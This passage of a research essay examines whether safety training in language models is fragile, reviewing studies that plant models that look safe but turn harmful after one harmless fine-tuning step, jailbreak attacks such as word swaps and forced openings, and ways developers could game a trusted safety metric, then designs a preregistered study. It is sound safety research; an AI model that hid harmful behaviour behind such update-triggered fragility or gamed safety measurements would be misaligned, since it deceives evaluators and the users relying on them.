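In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. They insert an invertible matrix A and its inverse between two linear layers, so that W₂A⁻¹·AW₁ = W₂W₁. This leaves every output the same but changes the gradients with respect to the weights. Under mild conditions, for any forbidden answer and any training data, some choice of A makes the model give that answer after a single gradient step. Therefore, neither unlimited queries nor any slope or curvature around a prompt can certify that a model will stay safe after an update.

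To show that such models can exist in practice, they trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B with a loss that rewarded safe answers at the current weights and harmful answers at the weights the model would have after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, before and after one training step on various harmless datasets.

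| Model | Before | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one.

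These results are for a step size of 10⁻⁴. The method also worked at 10⁻³, where safe responses fell to 3% in both fragile models, although that step broke the ordinary Mistral as well. It failed at 10⁻⁵, as the Llama model trained for that step size gave safe responses to only 54% of requests before the step and 53% after it. Bakman and colleagues trained and tested each model at the same step size, so it is unclear whether a model trained for 10⁻⁴ would still give safe responses after a smaller step.

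They created this fragility on purpose, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces it. Unlike the networks in the proof, their fragile language models don't compute exactly the same function as the originals, so the geometry around harmful prompts might differ between the two. No one seems to have measured whether it does.

### The alignment-collapse theory

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why harmless fine-tuning damages safety when nobody has planted anything. They measure parameter curvature with the Fisher information matrix F, which averages the outer product of the gradient of an answer's log-probability with itself. If the weights move by Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The theory has three conditions:

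1. Only a few directions in the weights have high curvature for safety.
2. The fine-tuning gradient at first has almost no component along them.
3. The fine-tuning loss is itself curved, so that the gradient turns towards those directions as training goes on.

A model with two weights, u and s, illustrates this. Suppose safety depends only on s, with a loss of ½λs², and the fine-tuning loss is −u − c·u·s. At u = s = 0 the gradient points only along u, so the first step doesn't affect safety. But as u grows, the second term starts to change s, which reaches about ct²/2 after training time t. The loss of safety is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

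This is the paper's "quartic law". It predicts little change at first and then a steep rise. Springer and colleagues use it to explain rapid collapse, but for small t a quartic curve rises more slowly than the quadratic one that results if the gradient has a component along s from the start. The law covers only early training, and the main proof assumes a model that starts out exactly optimal for safety. The second condition may often fail, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful updates overlap.

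The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. A few eigenvalues of F were much larger than the rest, consistent with the first condition. This was partly a result of how Springer and colleagues estimated F. They summed over gradients from 100 safe answers, so at most 100 of its 4,096 eigenvalues could be non-zero.

They also fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the weight change after a random projection to fewer dimensions. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary tasks. The score did not distinguish 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data, even though fine-tuning on them raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. It also did not track harmfulness under LoRA, a method that trains a small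 low-rank addition to the weights.

The score has two further weaknesses as a predictor. Computing it requires the final weight change, and by then a developer could test the new model directly. It also quadruples when the weight change doubles, whatever the direction, so the size of the change alone might separate the datasets just as well. Springer and colleagues did not compute the third condition, which they say takes too much computation, so the new part of the theory, the turning of the gradient, remains untested.

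### Flatter after safety training, but still fragile

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training that flattens curvature doesn't reliably make safety less fragile, though it should if sharp curvature causes the fragility. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned every weight on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

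| Extra safety examples | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

In both families, the 256 examples made the model look safer before fine-tuning but left it less safe afterwards. Ranking models by their responses to plain requests, which was the best way to rank their vulnerability to jailbreaks in the previous section, would have put these pairs in the wrong order. However, the fine-tuning was harsh enough to also cut one Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66% to 52%.

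Guo and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix for each block of weights from the gradients of refusals. The layer numbers they report fit Llama's 32 layers. Safety training reduced the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, that eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward output, compared with 1.2-fold in a model trained and measured on science questions.

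Part of the hundredfold drop may come from the model refusing more confidently. If a model refuses with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to the refusal margin is 1 − p, and the Fisher matrix contains the square of this gradient. Raising p from 50% to 95% reduces the square from 0.25 to 0.0025, a hundredfold drop even if the margin responds to the weights as before. Confidence can't explain all the changes in curvature, since the curvature of the middle layers kept falling after fine-tuning while that of the last layers rose. But the rise in the last layers appeared after safety had failed, so it couldn't have predicted the failure.

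Guo and colleagues argue that the damage occurs in the final layer, because copying that layer's output from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. I don't find this convincing. The model chooses the next token using only the final layer's output, so copying it would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage was. Their recovery results are more informative. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%, so the fine-tuning had probably not erased the model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

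High parameter curvature can even protect a model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rewrite a model's weights to raise its parameter curvature without changing its outputs, which forces anyone fine-tuning it to take smaller steps. The two-weight network shows how high curvature can either speed up training or prevent it. Close to a fitted target at x = 1, gradient descent becomes unstable when η exceeds 2/(a² + b²), which is 1 for the first setting and 0.02 for the second. At η = 0.001 the network changes 50 times as fast in the second setting, but at η = 0.5 it can train only in the first. We can therefore infer little about fragility from curvature without knowing the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can overcome the protection by making the model larger, which restores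 fast training.

### Safety basins

Another approach moves the weights by finite amounts, instead of taking derivatives, and tests the model's behaviour at each point. Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a model's weights in which it stays safe. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the basin is much wider in some directions than in others. They compared the alignment direction, the difference in weights between a chat model and its base model, with the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. The table shows how far the weights could move in each direction before safety failed.

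| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The quick loss of safety along the harmful direction is unsurprising, because harmful training produced that direction. Yang and colleagues also treat movement at right angles to the alignment direction as dangerous. But in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, including the random directions along which Peng and colleagues found a safety basin.

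The idea works better as a defence. Yang and colleagues penalised movement away from the alignment direction while fine-tuning Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without changing accuracy on the task. *LoX* (2025) describes a related defence that pushes an aligned model further along its safety direction, from a narrow valley into a flatter region where the same fine-tuning does less damage.

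To use basin width for prediction, a researcher would have to show that, among models that start out equally safe, those with wider basins before fine-tuning lose less safety afterwards. The comparison needs equally safe models because the VISAGE score, a common measure of basin width, averages the safety margin over many directions, so a model that is already less safe is likely to score lower.

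That may have happened in Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. On Qwen 2.5 7B, their own method had the highest VISAGE score, 56.1, and three others scored 32.1, 28.8 and 21.1. But the four methods already differed before the weights were perturbed, giving harmful answers to 1.5%, 3.4%, 19.3% and 24.7% of requests, respectively.

### A loss that keeps its shape

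Bach and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes the shape of a model's loss on harmful content. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on general instructions, and compared each model's loss on 330 harmful examples before and after. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.995, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of text. They also moved the weights of a Llama 3 8B model over a grid and compared how the loss curved across it. The pattern of curvature changed by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general instructions.

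They conclude that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour in place but shifts it to less influential parts of the weights. However, a correlation doesn't change when all examples shift by the same amount. If the losses on three harmful texts fall from 2, 4 and 6 to 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, the correlation is exactly 1, although all three texts have become more likely. The correlation was 0.995 even though LoRA fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5%, so the shape it measures can't be used to predict the loss of safety.

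Geometry may still help with repair. Bach and colleagues raise the loss on harmful examples by moving the weights along H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of that loss and H is the parameter curvature of the loss on useful examples. If g is (1, 1) and H has curvatures of 100 and 1 along the two axes, the step is (0.01, 1), so the weights move little in the direction where useful behaviour is most sensitive. On plain requests, this reduced Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0%. But it did not make the model's safety deep in the token sense. When they forced the response to begin with four tokens that were not a refusal, the repaired model gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the original.

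### Reversion to pretrained behaviour

An older explanation, from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), doesn't involve curvature. It treats a language model as a compressor of all its training data. In this theory, a small amount of new training changes how well the model fits each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Safety data is tiny compared with pretraining data, so the model loses its fit to safety data first and drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour.

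They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. More safety data doesn't always have this effect. The models that Guo and colleagues trained on 10,000 safety examples stayed safer than those trained on 256.

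In Huang, Chen and Dong's account (*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026), the variety of the safe answers also matters. They split the change in a model's safety into a "driving force" from the new data and a "rebound force" from the model's own distribution of answers. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound in a fully safe model is proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible next tokens. This sum is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 0.25 if four first tokens are equally likely, so the rebound is a quarter as strong in the second case.

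Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Among models with equal safety rates, those with narrower training lost safety faster when trained further on either harmful data or harmless Alpaca data. In experiments that also included Qwen3-8B, models that had reverted to the same score relearned a behaviour faster if their first training on it had been longer. Two models can therefore behave alike on a test but respond differently to the same training, even when nobody has tampered with them. The researchers did not measure the two forces, which are intractable at this scale, so the results support the theory's predictions rather than its mechanism.

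This suggests that input geometry could predict fragility indirectly. Jain and colleagues attributed the flat slopes around unsafe prompts to stock refusals, which are the narrowest kind of safety data. If both accounts are right, unusually flat slopes around unsafe prompts would suggest that further training could quickly undo the refusals. No published study appears to have tested this. A test would also have to show that slope predicts fragility better than a count of the different ways the model refuses.

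### What activation patterns could add

Activation patterns depend on the hidden neurons as well as the output, so they might contain some of the information that the function alone lacks, but they don't contain the scale of the weights. If the two-weight network is a·max(0, bx), its neuron is on for the same inputs whether (a, b) is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Activation patterns also wouldn't identify the networks in Bakman and colleagues' proof, because the extra matrices come after the last activation function.

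Activation patterns can reveal hidden neurons whose effects on the output cancel out. Adding 5·max(0, x − 1) − 5·max(0, x − 1) to a network leaves its outputs unchanged but adds a boundary at x = 1, which appears in the activation pattern. Suppose further training updates only the output weights and raises the output at x = 2. Both of the pair's weights increase, say to 5.01 and −4.99, so the pair now adds 0.02 to the output at that point. A network without the pair would lack this potential response to training.

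Patterns may also help to show which training data is dangerous. To first order, one step on a harmless example x′ changes the refusal margin on a harmful prompt x by

Δm(x) ≈ −η · ∇m(x) · ∇L(x′)

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. In a ReLU layer, a neuron that is off for either input contributes nothing to this product. A researcher could therefore count the neurons that are on for both the harmful prompts and a customer's training data. If 3,000 of a layer's 11,008 neurons are on for one and 2,000 for the other, chance alone would give an overlap of about 545. In Llama-type models, whose gates never close completely, the count would be only a rough guide.

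No one has tested whether this overlap predicts loss of safety. It would have to predict better than the gradients themselves, which also depend on the size of the weights. Even gradients have predicted only part of the damage. Guo and colleagues used two methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients should threaten safety least. In five of six comparisons, these examples did less harm than random ones, but every model trained on them still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

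## Running a study that could settle the question

Researchers have tested parts of the hypothesis on a few models at a time, but nobody seems to have measured geometry, depth and failures together across many models. To settle the question, researchers would need to train many models and choose their measurement before seeing any failures. Past work on similar predictors for image classifiers shows why both steps are necessary.

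### Predictors that looked good on a few models

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) cites two comparisons of image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The more accurate classifiers were easier to fool with adversarial images in one comparison, which had 18 models, but harder to fool in the other, which had eight. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

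Generalisation measures are numbers computed from a trained network and meant to predict how well it handles new data. Researchers have tested them on far larger sets of networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that most papers proposing such measures had studied only a small set of models. They trained over 10,000 networks, tested more than 40 measures, and found that some failed unexpectedly.

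*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that averaging over all the networks hides such failures. The study compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as depth, with ten training runs for each setting, and checked whether a measure predicted which setting would generalise worse. Some of the 24 measures did well on average, but every one picked the wrong setting in all the runs for at least one pair. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports similar worst-case failures for many measures on medical images.

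Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded pairs whose results differed by less than the noise, which left 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in network width. Scoring a measure on the other 3,672 would mostly have tested whether it could predict random variation.

Predictors of robustness have a similar history. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found much smaller input gradients in a network trained to resist adversarial images, and proposed that small gradients make a network hard to attack. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reported a strong correlation between robustness on new images and a loss that stays flat as the weights change. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim et al., 2023) then tested such measures on over 1,300 models, plus more than 100 from a public collection, to find out when they work. Research on refusals has not reached that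 stage, since Jain and colleagues measured slopes in only six small models.

### Building the models

The study could start from 12 pretrained open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from as many developers as possible. Most released chat models have already had safety training, so the researchers should give each pretrained model the same instruction training, with all refusals removed from the data. The data and code could come from Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models, which has published its whole post-training process.

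Each of these 12 bases then produces 11 models:

| Version | Further training | Models per base |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | 1 |
| Harmless | Ordinary instructions with ordinary answers | 1 |
| Opening only | Varied refusals, training only on their first five tokens | 3 |
| Deep | Varied refusals, half of them starting partway through a harmful answer | 3 |
| Stock phrase | The same one-sentence refusal every time | 3 |

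That makes 132 models, of which 108 have safety training. All 108 also train on harmless requests with ordinary answers, so they don't learn to refuse everything. For each of these models, the researchers draw the number of refusals at random, between 200 and 5,000, and flip a coin to decide whether to add translated refusals. If they repeated nine fixed recipes on every base, the study would have many models but only nine kinds of training to compare. The coin flip also makes coverage vary independently of token depth.

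The harmless run should save a copy each time its weights have moved as far as the weights moved in one of the safety runs, so that each safety-trained model has a control with the same amount of weight change. A few base models should also get the cookery controls described earlier.

The study needs the untouched and harmless models to test whether safety training changes the geometry, but it should exclude them when testing whether the geometry predicts failure. They would answer most harmful requests, so any measure that only separated models with safety training from those without it would appear to predict failure.

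### Choosing the measurement first

Five quantities, five distances and six positions in the response give 150 possible measurements. Even if none of them were related to failures, seven or eight would pass a 5% test by chance, on average. The researchers should therefore try out the options on two spare base models, publish their choice, and keep to it.

A reasonable main measurement is the breaking distance, an estimate of how far the prompt's embeddings have to move before the refusal margin reaches zero. The researchers measure the margin at the prompt, one step away in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and one step in the opposite direction. A step is the median distance from a token's embedding to its nearest neighbour, applied to the prompt as a whole, so it is about the size of the smallest one-word swap. They then fit a parabola to the three values and find where it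 reaches zero on the downhill side. If the margin at the prompt is already negative, they record a distance of zero, and if the parabola doesn't reach zero within ten steps, they record ten.

Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number doesn't change the breaking distance. A natural baseline for comparison is the straight-line distance, which is the margin divided by its slope at the prompt. If the straight-line distance predicts failures just as well, then accounting for the bends doesn't improve the prediction.

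The researchers measure the breaking distance on 300 harmful requests, at the first response token and after 20 tokens of a harmful answer. A model's score is the median over the requests, averaged over the two positions. Each measurement takes about as much compute as five forward passes, so each model needs about 3,000 passes. To test whether safety training changes the geometry at all, they also record the curvature and the share of gates that switch, around harmful, harmless and unrelated prompts.

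At the same time they record four rival predictors:

- the share of plain harmful requests that the model refuses
- the refusal margin at the first response token
- the average KL divergence from the untouched model over response tokens 6 to 40
- the drop in refusals after deleting the refusal direction

Before any attack begins, the researchers who produced the results file should publish its hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. Different people should then run the attacks.

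### Attacks and further training

The researchers can use forced openings and optimised suffixes to choose settings on the spare bases. They should score the main study on four other kinds of attack: automated swaps of up to three words, role-play scripts, translations, and requests spread over several messages. Forced openings are unsuitable for the main study anyway, because they measure token depth almost directly.

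Word swaps should be the main test because they stay close to the prompt. The researchers would report results for the other three attacks separately. A positive result for word swaps alone would be less useful to a developer than a positive result for all four attacks.

Attacking the models will probably take far more computing time than measuring the geometry. The six methods of Beyer and colleagues took almost half an hour of computing per request, so attacking 108 models with 100 requests each would take about 5,400 hours. With 100 requests, the standard error of a model's failure rate is at most five percentage points, which is accurate enough if failure rates differ widely between models. But if all the models fail on around 5% of requests, and their true rates have a standard deviation of three points, sampling noise would shrink a correlation of 0.3 to about 0.24, and the study would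 need more requests or more models.

The researchers test further training by fine-tuning a fresh copy of each of the 108 models on the same 100 harmless Alpaca examples, then counting harmful answers to plain requests. They should do this at two learning rates, with one chosen beforehand as the main test, because high parameter curvature can speed up training at one rate and prevent it at another. They should also test general knowledge, since a badly damaged model may stop refusing for reasons largely unrelated to its safety training.

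### How many models the study needs

The decisive test is whether the breaking distance predicts anything about failure rates that the four rival predictors don't. The researchers use the four rivals to predict each model's failure rate and, separately, its breaking distance, then record the errors in both predictions. The correlation between the two sets of errors is a partial correlation. It should be negative if models with shorter breaking distances than predicted fail more often than predicted.

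The number of models needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3 + k

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power, so the study would detect a real correlation of that size four times out of five. The number of quantities adjusted for, k, is 17 in this design: the four rivals, 11 for differences among the 12 bases, and two for differences among the three kinds of safety training.

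| Correlation | Independent models, no adjustments | With 17 adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 24 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 211 |

With 108 models, the study can detect a partial correlation of 0.3. A smaller correlation would hardly matter in practice, because even one of 0.3 reduces the typical prediction error by less than 5%, compared with 13% for a correlation of 0.5. A study of 24 models could detect only a strong relationship. If it found a correlation of zero, the 95% interval would still run from −0.40 to 0.40.

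Adjusting for the kind of safety training makes the test stricter. The researchers should also report the result without this adjustment, because an outside evaluator may not know how a company trained its model and could find geometry useful even if it revealed only the kind of training.

Adding checkpoints does not make up for the shortage of models. Suppose someone measures ten checkpoints from each of 24 models, and any two checkpoints of the same model correlate at 0.9 in both breaking distance and failure rate. The 240 measurements then contain about as much information as 29 independent models. Treating them as 240 independent models would suggest that the study could detect a correlation as small as 0.18, when the smallest it could detect is about 0.5.

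### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two models trained from the same base give these readings on one harmful request, at the first response token:

| Reading | Stock-phrase model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin one step uphill | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Margin at the prompt | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Margin one step downhill | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Slope at the prompt | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Straight-line distance | 16 | 6 |
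| Breaking distance | 1.6 | 6 |

The parabola for the stock-phrase model is 8 − 2.1t − 1.9t², which reaches zero at t = 1.6. This breaking distance is much shorter than the other model's because the margin falls steeply a little way from the prompt. At the prompt itself, the stock-phrase model looks safer because it has the larger margin and the smaller slope.

Over all the requests and both positions, the stock-phrase model's score is 1.4, while the adjustments predict 1.9. Its failure rate under word swaps is 61%, while the adjustments predict 55%. The model therefore has a shorter distance and fails more often than expected, as the hypothesis predicts.

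Across the 108 models, the plain correlation between breaking distance and failure rate is −0.58. After the adjustments it is −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.13. The result for word swaps is therefore negative, because breaking distance mostly repeats the information in the rival measures, and the interval rules out an extra contribution as large as −0.3.

For further training, the partial correlation is −0.41, with an interval from −0.57 to −0.22. Adjusting for the straight-line distance as well changes it only to −0.38, so the bends contain information that the margin and slope do not. In this invented study, geometry helps predict which models will lose their safety after fine-tuning, but doesn't help predict jailbreaks.

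### Results for and against each claim

The researchers should publish rules like these along with the choice of measurement:

| Claim | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training changes the geometry | Curvature around harmful prompts differs from the matched harmless models in the same direction in at least 10 of 12 bases, and by more than around unrelated prompts | The average difference is under 10%, and so is every value in its 95% interval |
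| The change tracks depth | At equal margins, curvature is lower in the deep models than in the opening-only ones in at least 10 of 12 bases | Stock-phrase models have curvature as low as the deep ones, or the deep models have higher curvature |
| Geometry adds to the rivals | The 95% interval for the partial correlation lies entirely below zero | The interval excludes −0.3 and includes zero |

Agreement in at least 10 of 12 bases would happen by chance about 4% of the time if either direction counts, and 2% if only one does. The table's rule on depth commits the researchers to lower curvature, but they could choose higher curvature instead if they do so before measuring the main models. That rule covers token depth, so the translated refusals need their own rule, comparing measurements around requests in the added languages with measurements around the same requests in English.

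Results that meet neither condition leave the claim undecided. If geometry added nothing, a study of 108 models would reach the negative verdict about 80% of the time. The researchers should give separate verdicts for jailbreaks and further training, because counting a success in either as support for the claim would nearly double the chance of a false positive.

They should also repeat the main test with each base left out in turn, and report the result for every base. A correlation that disappears without one model family is of little use to people working on other families. However, a worst-case rule like that of Dziugaite and colleagues would be too strict with only nine safety-trained models per base.

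### How the study could go wrong

Scale can still affect the curvature measurements, though not the breaking distance. Dividing the curvature by the typical size of the margin over a fixed set of prompts removes this effect.

Stock refusals could make the first claim look confirmed when it isn't, so the study includes stock-phrase models to detect this. If these models have breaking distances as long as those of the deep models but fail more often, the measurement reflects uniform wording rather than depth.

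Researchers who choose attacks after seeing the results can easily find a correlation that isn't real, since even four kinds of attack can be pooled in 15 ways. Choosing the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful this late carries the same risk, so they should choose both beforehand and hide from the judge which version of the model wrote each answer.

The hardest problem comes after a successful study, because developers who know that evaluators trust breaking distance can train models to have long breaking distances. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* already raises the idea of adding a penalty on gradients to the training loss. Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple example of how a good predictor can stop working once someone manipulates it. For a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, one bound on the error grows with the length of the weight vector. If someone doubles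 the weights after training, the bound doubles, but the classifier makes the same decisions.

The researchers can test for this by training one more opening-only model per base and penalizing short breaking distances during training. If the distances grow but word swaps succeed as often as before, the measurement works only on models that nobody has trained to score well on it. If word swaps also succeed less often, the penalty may be useful for training, though the researchers should confirm the improvement with attacks that don't use gradients. Auditors could also make the measurement harder to train against by keeping their prompts and step lengths secret.

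### Running it on closed models

No single company has enough independently trained models to repeat the whole study. A more realistic plan is to fit the prediction on the open models, publish it, and check whether it holds for a few closed ones. Testing a closed model requires gradients with respect to its input embeddings, a version from before safety training, and permission to fine-tune copies. A company's own staff could run this test. Outside evaluators have more access than they used to, but possibly not enough.

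OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators may get model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the assessment. Gradients are not on the list, although it isn't presented as complete. Evaluators can usually compute gradients if they can run their own code on a checkpoint, but not if they can only sample text from it.

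The four agreements differ in how well they suit this study:

- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals, so it is the likeliest to have the necessary access. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.
- Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, will get selected training checkpoints, along with tools and computing power for its own tests. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work at OpenAI for four months.
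- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, will sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Sampling alone would not be enough.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks with a handful of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can use some of their own tools, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

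Access to checkpoints matters because the final model alone doesn't show what safety training changed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly for earlier access because some of the most severe risks arise long before a model's release. But critics, including Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, consider the evaluators' access under the new agreements too limited, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Transluce, which can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI declined, could ask for gradients and publish the answer.

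METR may be better placed at Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic says it has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the team's tools are roughly those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. This access may not include gradients or permission to fine-tune, so METR would have to ask before planning the study.

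If a company won't give evaluators access to gradients, it could run their published code itself and return only the measurements. The evaluators could first check the code on an open model with known results, but they would still have to trust the company to run it unchanged on its closed model.

Publishing the results could also be difficult. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but Сизов writes that it can require METR to remove details of model architecture, which might include the number of gates or the size of the embeddings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Publishing a decision rule in advance would help, because METR could then report whether a closed model's failures fell within the predicted range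 without revealing the readings behind the prediction.
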